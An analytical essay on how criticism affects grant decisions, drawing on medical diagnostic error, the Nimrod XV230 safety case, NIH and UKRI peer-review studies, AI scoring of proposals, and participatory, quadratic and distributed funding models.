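Medical researchers have studied premature closure for longer than anyone in grantmaking. In diagnosis, it means a doctor settles on an explanation and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found that premature closure was the most common single cause.

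Suppose a patient has chest pain after a heavy meal. The doctor suspects indigestion and prescribes an antacid, and when the patient feels better, the doctor doesn't order a heart test. The improvement is weaker evidence for indigestion than it seems, because pain from a heart problem can also come and go. An applicant's statement that everything is under control is similar, since the applicant would be fairly likely to say so whether or not it was true.

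Studies like this begin with cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how often doctors stopped just as early and were right. An investigator who knows the correct diagnosis may also find the mistake more obvious than it was at the time. And the doctor in the example convinced himself of his conclusion, whereas a grantmaker hears one from someone who wants money. The medical research makes it plausible that trained people stop too soon, but it doesn't show that proposers' replies cause this.

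A British military disaster shows that people can produce a lot of paperwork about a question without really asking it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that is supposed to set out the evidence that a machine is safe enough for its job. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

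The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. With proper care, the people who wrote it would have found the fire risk, and the aircraft would not have been lost. But many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". In a 2013 speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described the result as a large amount of paper saying the aircraft was safe.

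Thirty years of successful flying is some evidence of safety, but not much evidence against a rare fire. A fleet with a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still have a 55 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. People who treated the record as an answer had little reason to look hard at the fuel pipes, and once the document existed, they could show it to anyone who asked about safety.

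Grant applications have the same problem on a smaller scale. Many funders ask applicants to list their project's risks and how they will reduce them. An applicant who is sure the project is harmless will answer quickly, and a funder may then treat the answer as proof that somebody thought about the risks. An independent adviser didn't prevent this with the Nimrod, so adding a reviewer may not prevent it with a grant unless the reviewer starts from the possibility that the project is unsafe.

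The Nimrod is only one case, and people know about it because the aircraft crashed. Nobody has counted the safety cases that engineers wrote in the same spirit for machines that turned out to be fine. The trouble also didn't begin with someone dismissing a critic, so the case is better evidence that a prior belief can leave an inquiry without substance than that a reassuring reply can end one.

### Four exchanges about AI safety funding

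A few public exchanges about AI safety grants show different ways a question can end, but they are too few to suggest how often each occurs. The people who replied were mostly answering strangers in their spare time, and they were generally more open than funders who publish nothing.

The best reply came from the hostel founder in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 round. He described his dealings with the press, which led Habryka to withdraw most of a criticism. Readers couldn't easily verify how many media requests the founder had refused, but he gave a number that someone could have disproved. His reply ended the question, justifiably as far as anyone can tell.

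Ethan Cole's suggestion that grantmaking.ai's reviewers first score proposals privately got a different kind of reply. Brooks said the team had considered hiding the scores and decided against it. That was candid and didn't claim that the problem was solved, so it would be unfair to call it a reassurance. But it left the risk of herding unchanged, and a grantmaker who skimmed the thread might remember only that the team had considered the issue.

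In an earlier exchange about the same platform's plans, Chris Leong asked about the downsides, Brooks answered, and nobody pursued the matter in the thread. But Leong had chosen to send his detailed thoughts privately, and by June the platform was offering funders access to private comments. The organisers had evidently kept working on the question, though the silence in the thread gave no sign of it. Brooks's reply was also useful because it named specific options for handling negative comments, which readers could compare with what the platform later did.

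Critics of the plan to give olympiad students copies of a novel never got a full answer about whether the books would do any good. Habryka's reply didn't persuade them to drop the question. The fund went ahead anyway, and there is no record that the critics' doubts changed its recommendation.

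## How criticism changes funding decisions

A criticism can still stand after the applicant replies and yet not affect the funding decision, because someone has to decide how much weight to give it. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), at least three panel members each write a critique of an application and give it a preliminary score. The full panel then discusses the critiques and votes on a final score, according to *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*. An advisory council also considers whether the project fits the agency's mission. AI safety funders are less formal and seldom publish scores, so most of the evidence about what happens to written objections comes from NIH and similar agencies.

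### From weaknesses to scores

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on its score or on its strengths and weaknesses. The result seemed to depend more on which reviewer an application got than on the research it proposed.

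Each reviewer was consistent, but they didn't agree on how many points to deduct for a given number of weaknesses, as one of the researchers explains in Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018). Even if a commenter convinces three reviewers that an experiment lacks a control group, one might deduct two points, another half a point, and the third nothing, on the assumption that the applicants will add a control group.

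The 25 applications were all fairly good, which made agreement harder. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, averaged between 0.50 and 0.65 depending on the funder, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. Earlier studies put the reliability of a single reviewer's score between 0.17 and 0.37. At that level, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, more than most AI safety proposals could expect to get.

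Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable tendencies to be harsh or lenient accounted for only 3 percent of the disagreement between them, so a funder could remove little of it by adjusting those reviewers' scores. About a quarter of the disagreement came from the applications, some of which divided reviewers more than others did, and more than half had no identifiable source.

Discussion helps less than it appears to, because reviewers come to agree with their own panel but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement of 0.08 among individual NIH reviewers, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After panels met, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05. The Finnish panels described earlier also moved further apart after discussion. Pier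 (2017) examined how reviewers' way of talking in these meetings may contribute to the problem.

*Exploring the potential role of community engagement* describes two panels that discussed the same four proposals, starting from the same scores and written comments by the original reviewers. The panels mostly talked about similar issues, but they described the strengths and weaknesses differently and made different scoring decisions on all four. One panel included community members and the other had only scientists, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a critic whose objection reaches a panel can't predict how the panel will use it.

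### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015) found that scores, though noisy, still picked out the better research among more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded, which makes the noise less worrying. A grant whose score was one standard deviation worse led to 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

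Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the top 20 percent. Agencies like NIH now typically fund only the top 10 to 20 percent of applications, so most of the hard decisions are among these high scorers. Within the top 20 percent, scores hardly predicted productivity. In a pair of one productive and one unproductive grant, the productive one would have the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The same researchers argue in *Research Funding* for choosing some grants by lottery, so the result suits their case, but two earlier and smaller NIH studies had also found that scores were weak predictors.

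The two findings are compatible, because a score could be precise enough to separate the 5th percentile from the 45th but not the 12th from the 16th. *Alternative models* suggests that most of the predictive power within the top 20 percent comes from the top 2 percent. Even there, reviewers may partly be recognising famous applicants, whose papers would attract citations anyway. But Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' publication records and institutions, so fame is unlikely to explain their whole result.

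Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that this kind of study can't properly test the scores. Both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the reviews, so they had a stake in the answer, but their objections are good. NIH funds few applications with poor scores, and it doesn't choose those few at random. A programme director may have had a good reason to make an exception. NIH's institutes also negotiate with applicants to address problems reviewers identified.

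Negotiation matters most for anyone interested in criticism. Suppose a reviewer notices a missing control group and gives the application a mediocre score. The applicants add the control group, NIH funds them, and the experiment succeeds. The criticism improved the experiment, but in a study of scores and citations, the mediocre score would count as a failed prediction.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether a design was sound. Chen and colleagues found that researchers go on citing papers after a journal has published a critical letter about them. So even if NIH scores predicted citations perfectly, this wouldn't show that reviewers had screened out flawed experiments.

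### Why a good comment is hard to see in the results

Noise in reviewers' scores also hides the effect of criticism on which proposals get funded. Suppose a funder averages three reviewers' scores, and the scores for any one proposal have a standard deviation of one point. The average then has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58 points. If a commenter finds a real flaw and all three reviewers take off 0.3 points, the average falls by about half its standard error.

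A critical comment that everyone accepts lowers a proposal's chance of funding from 50 to 30 percent if the proposal deserved a score exactly on the funding line, and from 96 to 89 percent if it deserved a full point more. The comment therefore usually leaves the decision unchanged. When it does change the decision, an outsider can't tell whether the cause was the comment or bad luck with reviewers.

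Suppose the funder opens half of its borderline proposals to public comment, and commenters find such a flaw in one out of ten. The share that gets funded would fall from 50 to 48 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the funder would need about 9,800 proposals in each half. By comparison, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants by mid-2026. If the funder could look only at the flawed proposals, whose chance of funding falls from 50 to 30 percent, it would need about 93 in each group.

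These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same problem. Public comments on AI safety proposals could be improving a fair number of decisions without changing the totals enough for anyone to notice. The improvement would probably not show up in citations either, if comments mostly replace one borderline project with another that scored about the same.

### Why specialists give lower scores

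Comments from people who work on the same problem should be the most useful, but they are also likely to be more negative. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, showed this negativity in a real grant competition at an American medical school for research ideas about endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Applicants and evaluators didn't know each other's names, and the evaluators worked alone.

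The evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those whose work was furthest away. Proposals were assigned at random, so specialists didn't score lower because they received worse ones. One point is a lot in a close competition. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of everyone's, the average proposal moved almost 32 places, compared with 50 if the 150 proposals were shuffled at random. Some of that movement is noise, because an average of a few experts' scores varies more than an average of 15 scores.

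The data don't fit very well with the idea that specialists marked down their rivals. A rival should be hardest on work that is both new and close to their own, and there was no sign of this. Scores also fell steadily as the evaluator's work got closer to the proposal, with no sudden drop for direct competitors, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they notice more flaws. Anyone can understand what a proposal would achieve if it worked, but it takes a specialist to notice that an antibody doesn't bind to the right protein, or that a probe is detecting the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. This is the most plausible explanation, and if it's right, a low score from a specialist is good evidence of a flaw. But the experiment didn't count flaws, and nobody knew which proposals were any good. Specialists may also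 have higher standards because they compare every idea with the best work in their field. An ordinary proposal might impress a generalist who has never seen that work.

Specialists don't agree with one another more than generalists do. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found that pairs of reviewers, expert or not, agreed about whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. Hesselberg's team found slightly more disagreement among specialists. This is some evidence against the idea that specialists see more, because they should agree more if they were all seeing the same hidden flaws. It doesn't refute the idea, though. In the planted-error studies, the typical reviewer found only a minority of the errors, so two specialists could each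 notice a real flaw that the other had missed.

Boudreau's team found a separate penalty for novelty. The most unusual fifth of proposals got the lowest scores, while a little novelty helped. Specialists were no harder on unusual ideas than other reviewers were, so hostility to new ideas can't alone explain the lower scores specialists give. The evidence about novelty is weaker, because the researchers couldn't assign novelty at random and could examine it in only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations. Unusual ideas may also be worse on average. But a funder looking for rare, large successes should worry less about the average than most funders, and would lose more if reviewers misjudged the exceptions.

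Volunteers choose what to read, so a public platform will attract specialists to some proposals and not others. If specialists give scores with their comments, a proposal that a specialist has reviewed starts a point behind one that no specialist has read. A grantmaker could partly correct for this by asking how the same specialist scored other proposals equally close to their work, but finding a specialist for the second proposal would be better.

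### How other people's opinions move a score

On platforms where reviewers can see one another's scores, a criticism may also spread without anyone repeating the argument behind it. The best evidence comes from *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), in which Lane and colleagues showed fabricated scores to reviewers at Harvard Medical School. Low scores had about 1.7 times as much effect on the reviewers' own scores as high scores did.

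This puts proposals that divide opinion at a disadvantage. Suppose two reviewers love a proposal, two dislike it, and each pair then sees the other's scores. Going by Lane's averages, the first two scores drop by 0.75 points and the other two rise by 0.43, so the overall average falls by 0.16. If all four reviewers had considered the proposal decent, its average wouldn't change. A funder that wants to make risky bets could therefore end up with safer ones just by letting its reviewers see each other's scores.

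Paying more attention to a low score can be reasonable, because one fatal flaw can ruin an experiment that is otherwise excellent, and a colleague's low score may mean they have found one. Reviewers who saw lower scores did write more about weaknesses when they explained their changes, which suggests that they went back and looked for them. But the scores were made up, so no colleague had found anything. A false criticism on a public platform could do the same damage, and it would be harder to undo if the grantmaker remembers only that somebody gave the project a 3.

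A trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning found no evidence that reviewers follow whoever opens the discussion. *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, by Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, covers 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. The organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for about half of the papers, chosen at random, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the rest. Herding of this kind should have raised acceptance rates in the positive group. The rates didn't differ measurably, although with groups of this size, a gap of less than about five percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

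The trial by Stelmakh and colleagues tested only the order of speaking, which is too narrow a basis for their conclusion that conferences don't need specific measures against herding. The reviewers had already written their own reviews, and the organisers asked both sides for their arguments. Lane's reviewers had also formed an opinion first, but they then saw scores without reasons. People may find it easier to resist an opening argument when they know a reply is coming than to resist a bare number they can't argue with. Both trials are compatible with a grant platform collecting independent scores first and then making sure that both a supporter and a critic speak.

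Other information has no visible effect even when it is true and relevant. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which randomly chosen reviewers received authors' declarations of payments from companies and other financial ties. Those reviewers rated papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, and reviewers who didn't get the declarations rated them 2.70. When authors had a conflict to declare, reviewers who got the declarations were slightly more generous, at 2.96 compared with 2.85, though chance could explain the difference.

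The reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers were nearly identical to their real scores. They may have been right not to adjust their scores. Company funding doesn't make a sample too small, and a reviewer who has checked the methods might reasonably stick to what they found. It's more worrying if they didn't know how to use the information. A declaration is a reason to suspect a problem, but it doesn't identify one, so the reviewer has to work out whether the payment affected, say, the choice of comparison drug, and how many points to deduct if it did.

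Many comments on AI safety proposals give grantmakers little to act on. For example, a commenter might write that the applicants used to work for the company whose model they will evaluate. This may be true and worth knowing, but it would be more useful to point out that the applicants plan to test the model only on the tasks it does best. The grantmaker could then ask for a different set of tasks.

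### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Funders have begun to consider letting AI do some of the scoring of proposals, mainly because they have too many to read. Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, rose by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That would cut the success rate to little more than a quarter of what it was.

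UKRI gave researchers access to past applications to see whether AI could help. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six models score 2,267 applications from 2023 in engineering, physical science and social science. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. The researchers asked it for each score ten times, with slightly different wording, and averaged the results.

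The correlations in the table measure how closely two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship. The last column converts each correlation into the approximate chance that two judges would agree on which of two proposals is better, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with no ties.

| Judges | Correlation | Agree on the better of two proposals |
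|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 | 58% |
| AI and one reviewer | 0.19 | 56% |
| AI and the reviewers' average | 0.26 | 59% |
| Two panel members | 0.38 | 63% |
| AI and one panel member | 0.14 | 55% |

The AI agreed with a reviewer almost as often as a second reviewer did, but much of this agreement could be chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The comparison also slightly favors the AI because its ten answers were averaged, which removes some of the noise, while each human gave only one. On the other hand, the AI saw only two sections of each application. UKRI's security rules also limited the researchers to fairly small models that they could run offline, so we can infer little from these results about what the strongest current models could do.

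Panel members agreed with each other much more than reviewers did, even though they scored only the better proposals, which should be harder to agree on. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members interpret the scale more consistently. But panel members had also read the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, so herding could explain some of their agreement. The AI hadn't read the reviews, which may be partly why it matched the panel so poorly.

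None of these numbers measures whether the AI noticed flaws. It could agree with reviewers because both give higher scores to fluent writing and fashionable topics. In an earlier test on 142 Swedish medical proposals, the same model matched experts better when it read only the title and summary (0.33) than when it read the whole proposal (0.24). The gap may be chance with so few proposals, but a model that matches experts just as well without the methods section probably isn't relying on reading it closely.

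### The AI rejections at CRANE

In June 2026 CRANE, a network of cybersecurity researchers that UKRI supports, offered about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to £50,000 each. CRANE (2026) said in its call for proposals that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Jones, 2026) reported on September 25 that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone had looked at them, although an applicant could easily have taken the call to mean that a person would read every proposal.

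If CRANE's tool agreed with experts about as well as Thelwall's best model did, rejecting the bottom half would have removed about three in ten of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top tenth, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. The tool may have been much better or worse, but a funder would need far stronger agreement before it could safely skip the human reading. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" also uses AI to pick out weak proposals, and has people quickly check them for mistakes by the AI.

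Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on October 5 that, after academics objected publicly, CRANE would redo the review for all the applications, including those the AI had let through. So public criticism can make a funder reopen its decisions within days. But these critics objected to the procedure, which they could understand without reading the proposals or knowing about cybersecurity. Half the applicants also had a direct interest in the outcome, whereas a critic who finds a flaw in one experiment may be the only person who cares about it.

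The second review could also show how many good proposals the AI rejected. CRANE would have to hide from its reviewers which half each proposal came from, and then publish the scores for both halves.

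## Letting communities and crowds choose grants

Accurate criticism doesn't affect what gets funded if the grantmaker ignores it. Some funders let people outside their staff, often the people the grants are meant to help, make part of the decision. This is usually called participatory grantmaking. A critic with a vote doesn't need to persuade a grantmaker, but may have to persuade many other voters. The table compares four arrangements by who holds the vote.

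| Arrangement | Who holds the vote | What someone who finds a flaw can do |
|---|---|---|
| Community panel | A few people affected by the grants | Argue with the other members before they decide |
| Open vote | Anyone who registers | Vote for something else, or campaign |
| Matching pool | Small donors, whose gifts steer a sponsor's money | Withhold a gift, or persuade others to |
| Review by fellow applicants | Everyone who applied in the same round | Give a low score and explain it in writing |

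### Panels of people affected by the grants

When a community panel chooses grants, the funder's staff usually collect the applications and remove the ineligible ones. A small group from the affected community, sometimes joined by donors, then reads and discusses the rest and chooses which to fund. The funder does its legal checks and pays the grants.

Panel members may know things that no outside expert does. Suppose a charity wants to teach disabled people in rural Uganda to lobby their local council, with weekly classes in the nearest town. A member who uses a wheelchair might point out that none of the buses to town can carry one, a problem that a professor of political science could easily miss.

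The Disability Rights Fund, which supports organisations run by people with disabilities, has used a participatory model since it began, and evaluators have studied it several times. Micaro, Nduwimfura and colleagues measured its progress in Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda from 2012 to 2014 against the fund's own framework of goals. The consultancy Universalia (2024) examined its work in three countries from 2019 to 2022 and tried to identify what the fund had contributed to a sample of advocacy successes. In its own summary, *What We Do*, the fund says that grantees gained confidence, became partners of government officials, and helped bring about disability rights laws and more inclusive responses to Covid-19.

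These evaluations covered results as well as fairness and trust, but the results came from giving money to disability groups, which an ordinary foundation could also have done. Testing whether the panel chose better would require giving the same applications to a conventional committee and following both sets of grants. None of the evaluations seems to have included this comparison, or a count of the design flaws that panel members found.

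In 2019 the Ford Foundation gave the fund $72,000 to look for evidence linking participatory grantmaking with effective grantmaking. With Ford's support, the fund published *Reflecting a Movement's Principles in Grantmaking Structure* (2021), which relied on a literature review, earlier evaluations, interviews and a workshop. These methods are good for learning what people value about taking part, but they can't show whether the panel's choices were better than a conventional committee's.

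The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, comes closer to public technical scrutiny. It posts grant applications on a public wiki, where volunteer editors can question a plan before a committee of volunteers reviews it. The wiki keeps every version of a page, so a researcher could count how many applicants changed their plans after a comment, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

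### Theatre projects on Kickstarter

An open vote is simpler. The organisers publish a list of projects, anyone who has registered can vote, and the most popular projects get funded until the money runs out. Many cities let residents decide part of the budget this way.

Voting works well when the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 percent chance of correctly judging whether a project is sound, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if the project has a flaw that is hard to see, and each voter has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, and adding more voters will make this worse. Voters who spot the flaw can change the result only by explaining it to the others.

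The best-known comparison of crowds and experts is *Wisdom or Madness?* by Mollick and Nanda (2016), which used theatre projects from Kickstarter, the largest crowdfunding site. Kickstarter backers spend their own money, which should make them more careful than people who vote for free. Mollick and Nanda asked a panel of national theatre experts to judge proposals that the crowd had already funded or turned down. They chose theatre because they expected the two groups' tastes to differ, but the experts and the crowd agreed significantly. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have rejected.

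Mollick and Nanda then found that projects only the crowd had favoured turned out no worse than those both groups had favoured. This is decent evidence that the experts would have turned away some good plays. The comparison is less informative about projects that only the experts liked, because Kickstarter projects get nothing if they miss their target, so most of these probably never happened as planned.

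Theatre backers, unlike readers of alignment research, are also customers, so they know best which plays they would like to see. Their support also helps a play succeed, because people who give money will probably buy tickets later. Support for the imaginary lie detector wouldn't make it any better at detecting lies. Audiences can also recognise a bad play on opening night, while a probe that only detects the instruction to lie could impress people for years. Crowds may do better at choosing field-building programmes, where the voters could include people who would attend.

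### Small gifts and a matching pool

In quadratic funding, a sponsor sets up a matching pool and the public decides where it goes by making small gifts. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed the method in 2018. If donors give a project amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its total is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and the sponsor pays the difference between this total and the gifts. The formula rewards the number of donors much more than the size of their gifts. In each row of the table, the public has given $100.

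| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Project's total | Paid by the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| 1 gift of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |

Sponsors' money is limited, so platforms usually scale the matches down to fit the pool. If these were the only three projects and the pool held $5,100, each would get half its calculated match.

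The formula has a good theoretical justification. Ordinary donors give too little to projects that benefit everyone, because each counts only their own benefit. Under quadratic funding, a selfish donor does best to keep giving until the value to them of one more dollar for the project equals √*c* divided by the sum of the square roots of everyone's contributions. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar the project receives is worth exactly one dollar to all of them together, which is also the point where a perfectly informed planner would stop.

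But the argument assumes that donors know what the project is worth to them, and a hidden design flaw makes them overestimate it. If one of the hundred $1 donors notices the flaw and withdraws, the total falls by $199, from $10,000 to $9,801 (99²). To cut the total in half, though, a critic would have to persuade about 29 of the hundred to withdraw. The basic formula also doesn't count objections from people who weren't going to give anyway.

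The formula also rewards cheating. A person with $100 who gives it through 100 fake accounts collects the $9,900 match. Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding since 2019, mostly for open-source software connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has struggled with such accounts for years. It began asking donors for digital credentials suggesting that each was a separate person, and later reduced the matches for groups of donors who all gave to the same projects. Reducing matches this way can also penalise honest people with similar interests, who could be most of the donors in a field as small as AI safety.

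Popularity has been harder to deal with, because the formula is designed to reward it. In an early 2020 round, one of the biggest winners in Gitcoin's media category was someone who promoted Ethereum on Twitter. People who enjoyed the posts may have thought the money was well spent. But an applicant with a large following has a large advantage over an unknown researcher with a better experiment, and it is much easier to ask followers for a dollar each than to fix an experiment's design.

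### Applicants who review each other

Astronomers devised a method that depends much less on popularity. Far more of them want time on large telescopes than can have it, and panels struggled to read all the proposals. In *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), Merrifield and Saari suggested sending each applicant a handful of other applicants' proposals to rank, then combining the rankings, a method now called distributed peer review.

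UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets out the rules for a current British trial in which applicants review each other's proposals. Each team nominates up to two reviewers and receives six to ten rival proposals. The reviewers have four weeks to score each one from 1 to 6 and explain the score in writing. UKRI rejects the application of any team that doesn't submit its reviews, barring extenuating circumstances. Moderators can exclude poor reviews. Applicants get the comments unedited but can't reply, so UKRI tells reviewers not to ask questions and to state any weakness outright.

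A rule against questions removes the discussion in which applicants could dismiss a concern with an empty promise to "control for it". The drawback is that applicants also can't correct a reviewer who has misread a sound project.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder independent of the carmaker, ran the most informative trial on grants, reported in *Applicants as reviewers* by Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025). It put 140 humanities and social science proposals through both distributed review and its normal process, in which staff made a shortlist and a panel of eight discussed it. In distributed review, the 323 applicants reviewed four or five proposals each, so each proposal got about ten reviews. The applicants recommended ten projects and the panel recommended eleven, but only three were on both lists.

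Random picks would have overlapped by less than one proposal on average, so the two methods agreed somewhat. A perfect match was unlikely because applicants' scores depended heavily on which reviewers they happened to get. When Butters and colleagues simulated rerunning the applicants' review, only about 5.5 of the ten winners won again. Differences between reviewers explained 20 percent of the variation in scores, compared with only 9 percent for differences between proposals.

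The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* describes the agreement between the applicants and the panel as high, because eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the final stage of the panel's process. That is stronger evidence of agreement if few of the 140 proposals got that far. The time savings are clearer. Each reviewer spent about 60 percent less time reading than a panel member did, or 87 percent less including the panel's meeting. But there were so many more reviewers that each proposal got at least three times as much reading, so the foundation saved its experts' time by using more of the applicants' time.

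The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that distributed review sped up decisions on a set of AI fellowships by 53 to 65 percent. The unit also found that scores became more consistent with more reviewers, rising from 0.4 with three to 0.7 with nine, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is about the increase expected from averaging alone. UKRI said in September 2026 that it would use the method more often for calls that attract many applications, and AHRC (2026), the British research council for the arts and humanities, is running its own trial.

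Stafford, who worked on the Volkswagen study, is more pessimistic about adding reviewers. Stafford writes in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of reviewers would have put the study's proposals in a stable order, probably because reviewers applied different standards. The British fellowships were all about how AI is changing science, which may have made their reviewers' judgments easier to reconcile. Even a stable score would be too high if most reviewers missed the same flaw.

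Telescopes provide far more data. In *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues found that applicants' reviews at the European Southern Observatory were statistically the same as a panel's. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), Carpenter and Corvillón examined more than 20,000 proposals to a large observatory in Chile, which switched from panels to distributed review in 2021. Broad patterns, such as which regions' astronomers tended to rank well, hardly changed. Individual proposals' ranks varied a great deal under both systems. The observatory also began hiding applicants' names at the time of the switch, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

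One step in ALMA's review process bears directly on public comments. After ranking their ten proposals, reviewers can read other reviewers' anonymous comments on them and revise their rankings. They changed only 6.5 percent of their rankings. Some may never have opened the comments, and others may have found nothing new in them. But even though these reviewers had a duty to judge the proposals and had just read them closely, criticism from their peers changed very few of their rankings.

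Reviewers at ALMA rated 10 percent of the written reviews as low quality. Each proposal gets ten reviews, so an applicant can expect about one of them to be poor. None of these studies planted errors or followed the winning projects to see whether their designs had worked.

### Marking down rivals

An applicant who reviews competitors has a reason to score them low, and there is good evidence that people do this in other settings. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) found that contestants on a crowdsourcing platform rated the same people lower when competing with them for a prize. Rivals at every skill level gave lower ratings to the most skilled contestants. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) cites an experiment by Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing in which stronger competition made reviews of creative work more self-serving and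 increased disagreement.

Stafford and the rest of the Volkswagen team found no sign of strategic scoring, and many reviewers gave rivals the highest score. Reviewers also had little to gain from marking rivals down. Each applicant scored at most five of the 139 competing proposals, and the foundation used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores. An applicant who marked down all five would have benefited only if one of them was just ahead of the applicant's own proposal at the cutoff.

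UKRI's new rules go further by dividing the proposals into two pools. Applicants in one pool review only proposals in the other, so no score can affect the reviewer's own rank. The algorithm also avoids having two teams review each other. These protections are sensible and take little effort, but along with the incentive to mark rivals down unfairly, they remove a useful one, since a rival who has to justify a low score has good reason to look hard for a real flaw.

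An older remedy discourages criticism more. Van den Besselaar and Mom (2026) report in *Experimenting with Grant Peer Review* that UKRI's fellowship trial gave applicants extra credit when the reviews they wrote resembled other reviewers', and warn that this encourages conservative reviewing. Suppose a quarter of reviewers notice that an experiment has no control group and give it a 2, while the rest give it a 5. The careful reviewers are 2.25 points from the average of 4.25 and the others only 0.75, so the reviewers who found the flaw get less credit.

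### Technical criticism, local knowledge and legitimacy

Of the four arrangements, only review by fellow applicants looks likely to add much technical criticism. Every proposal gets read, including the less interesting ones, and in a narrow call most readers understand the methods. A round for interpretability projects would probably include several people who have trained a probe, while a round open to all of AI safety would send some interpretability proposals to people who run summer schools. Van den Besselaar and Mom note that worries about confidentiality may also lead some applicants to seek funding elsewhere.

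Review might work better if reviewers only had to find proposals that can't succeed. Stafford suspects that reviewers would agree more about critical flaws than about excellence, and suggests asking them to pick out perhaps the worst 10 percent. Nobody has tested this on grants. In the planted-error studies, reviewers of the same paper often noticed different errors, which gives some reason for doubt, but reviewers might agree more readily once one of them had pointed out a flaw.

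Community panels add local knowledge, which is sometimes technical in its own way, as with the buses in Uganda. They also add legitimacy, because the people who must live with a decision have had a say in it. Who belongs on such a panel is less obvious in AI safety, because advanced AI could affect everyone. Former students could judge a training programme's plans, and staff who monitor deployed models could say whether they would use a lie detector. A random group of citizens might have a better claim than any grantmaker to decide which risks deserve the most money, but it couldn't be expected to find a fault in the lie detector's training data.

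Open votes and matching pools mainly measure how many people want something. That is useful when a tool depends on adoption, and a funder could treat the tool's popularity as evidence without letting it decide the grant.

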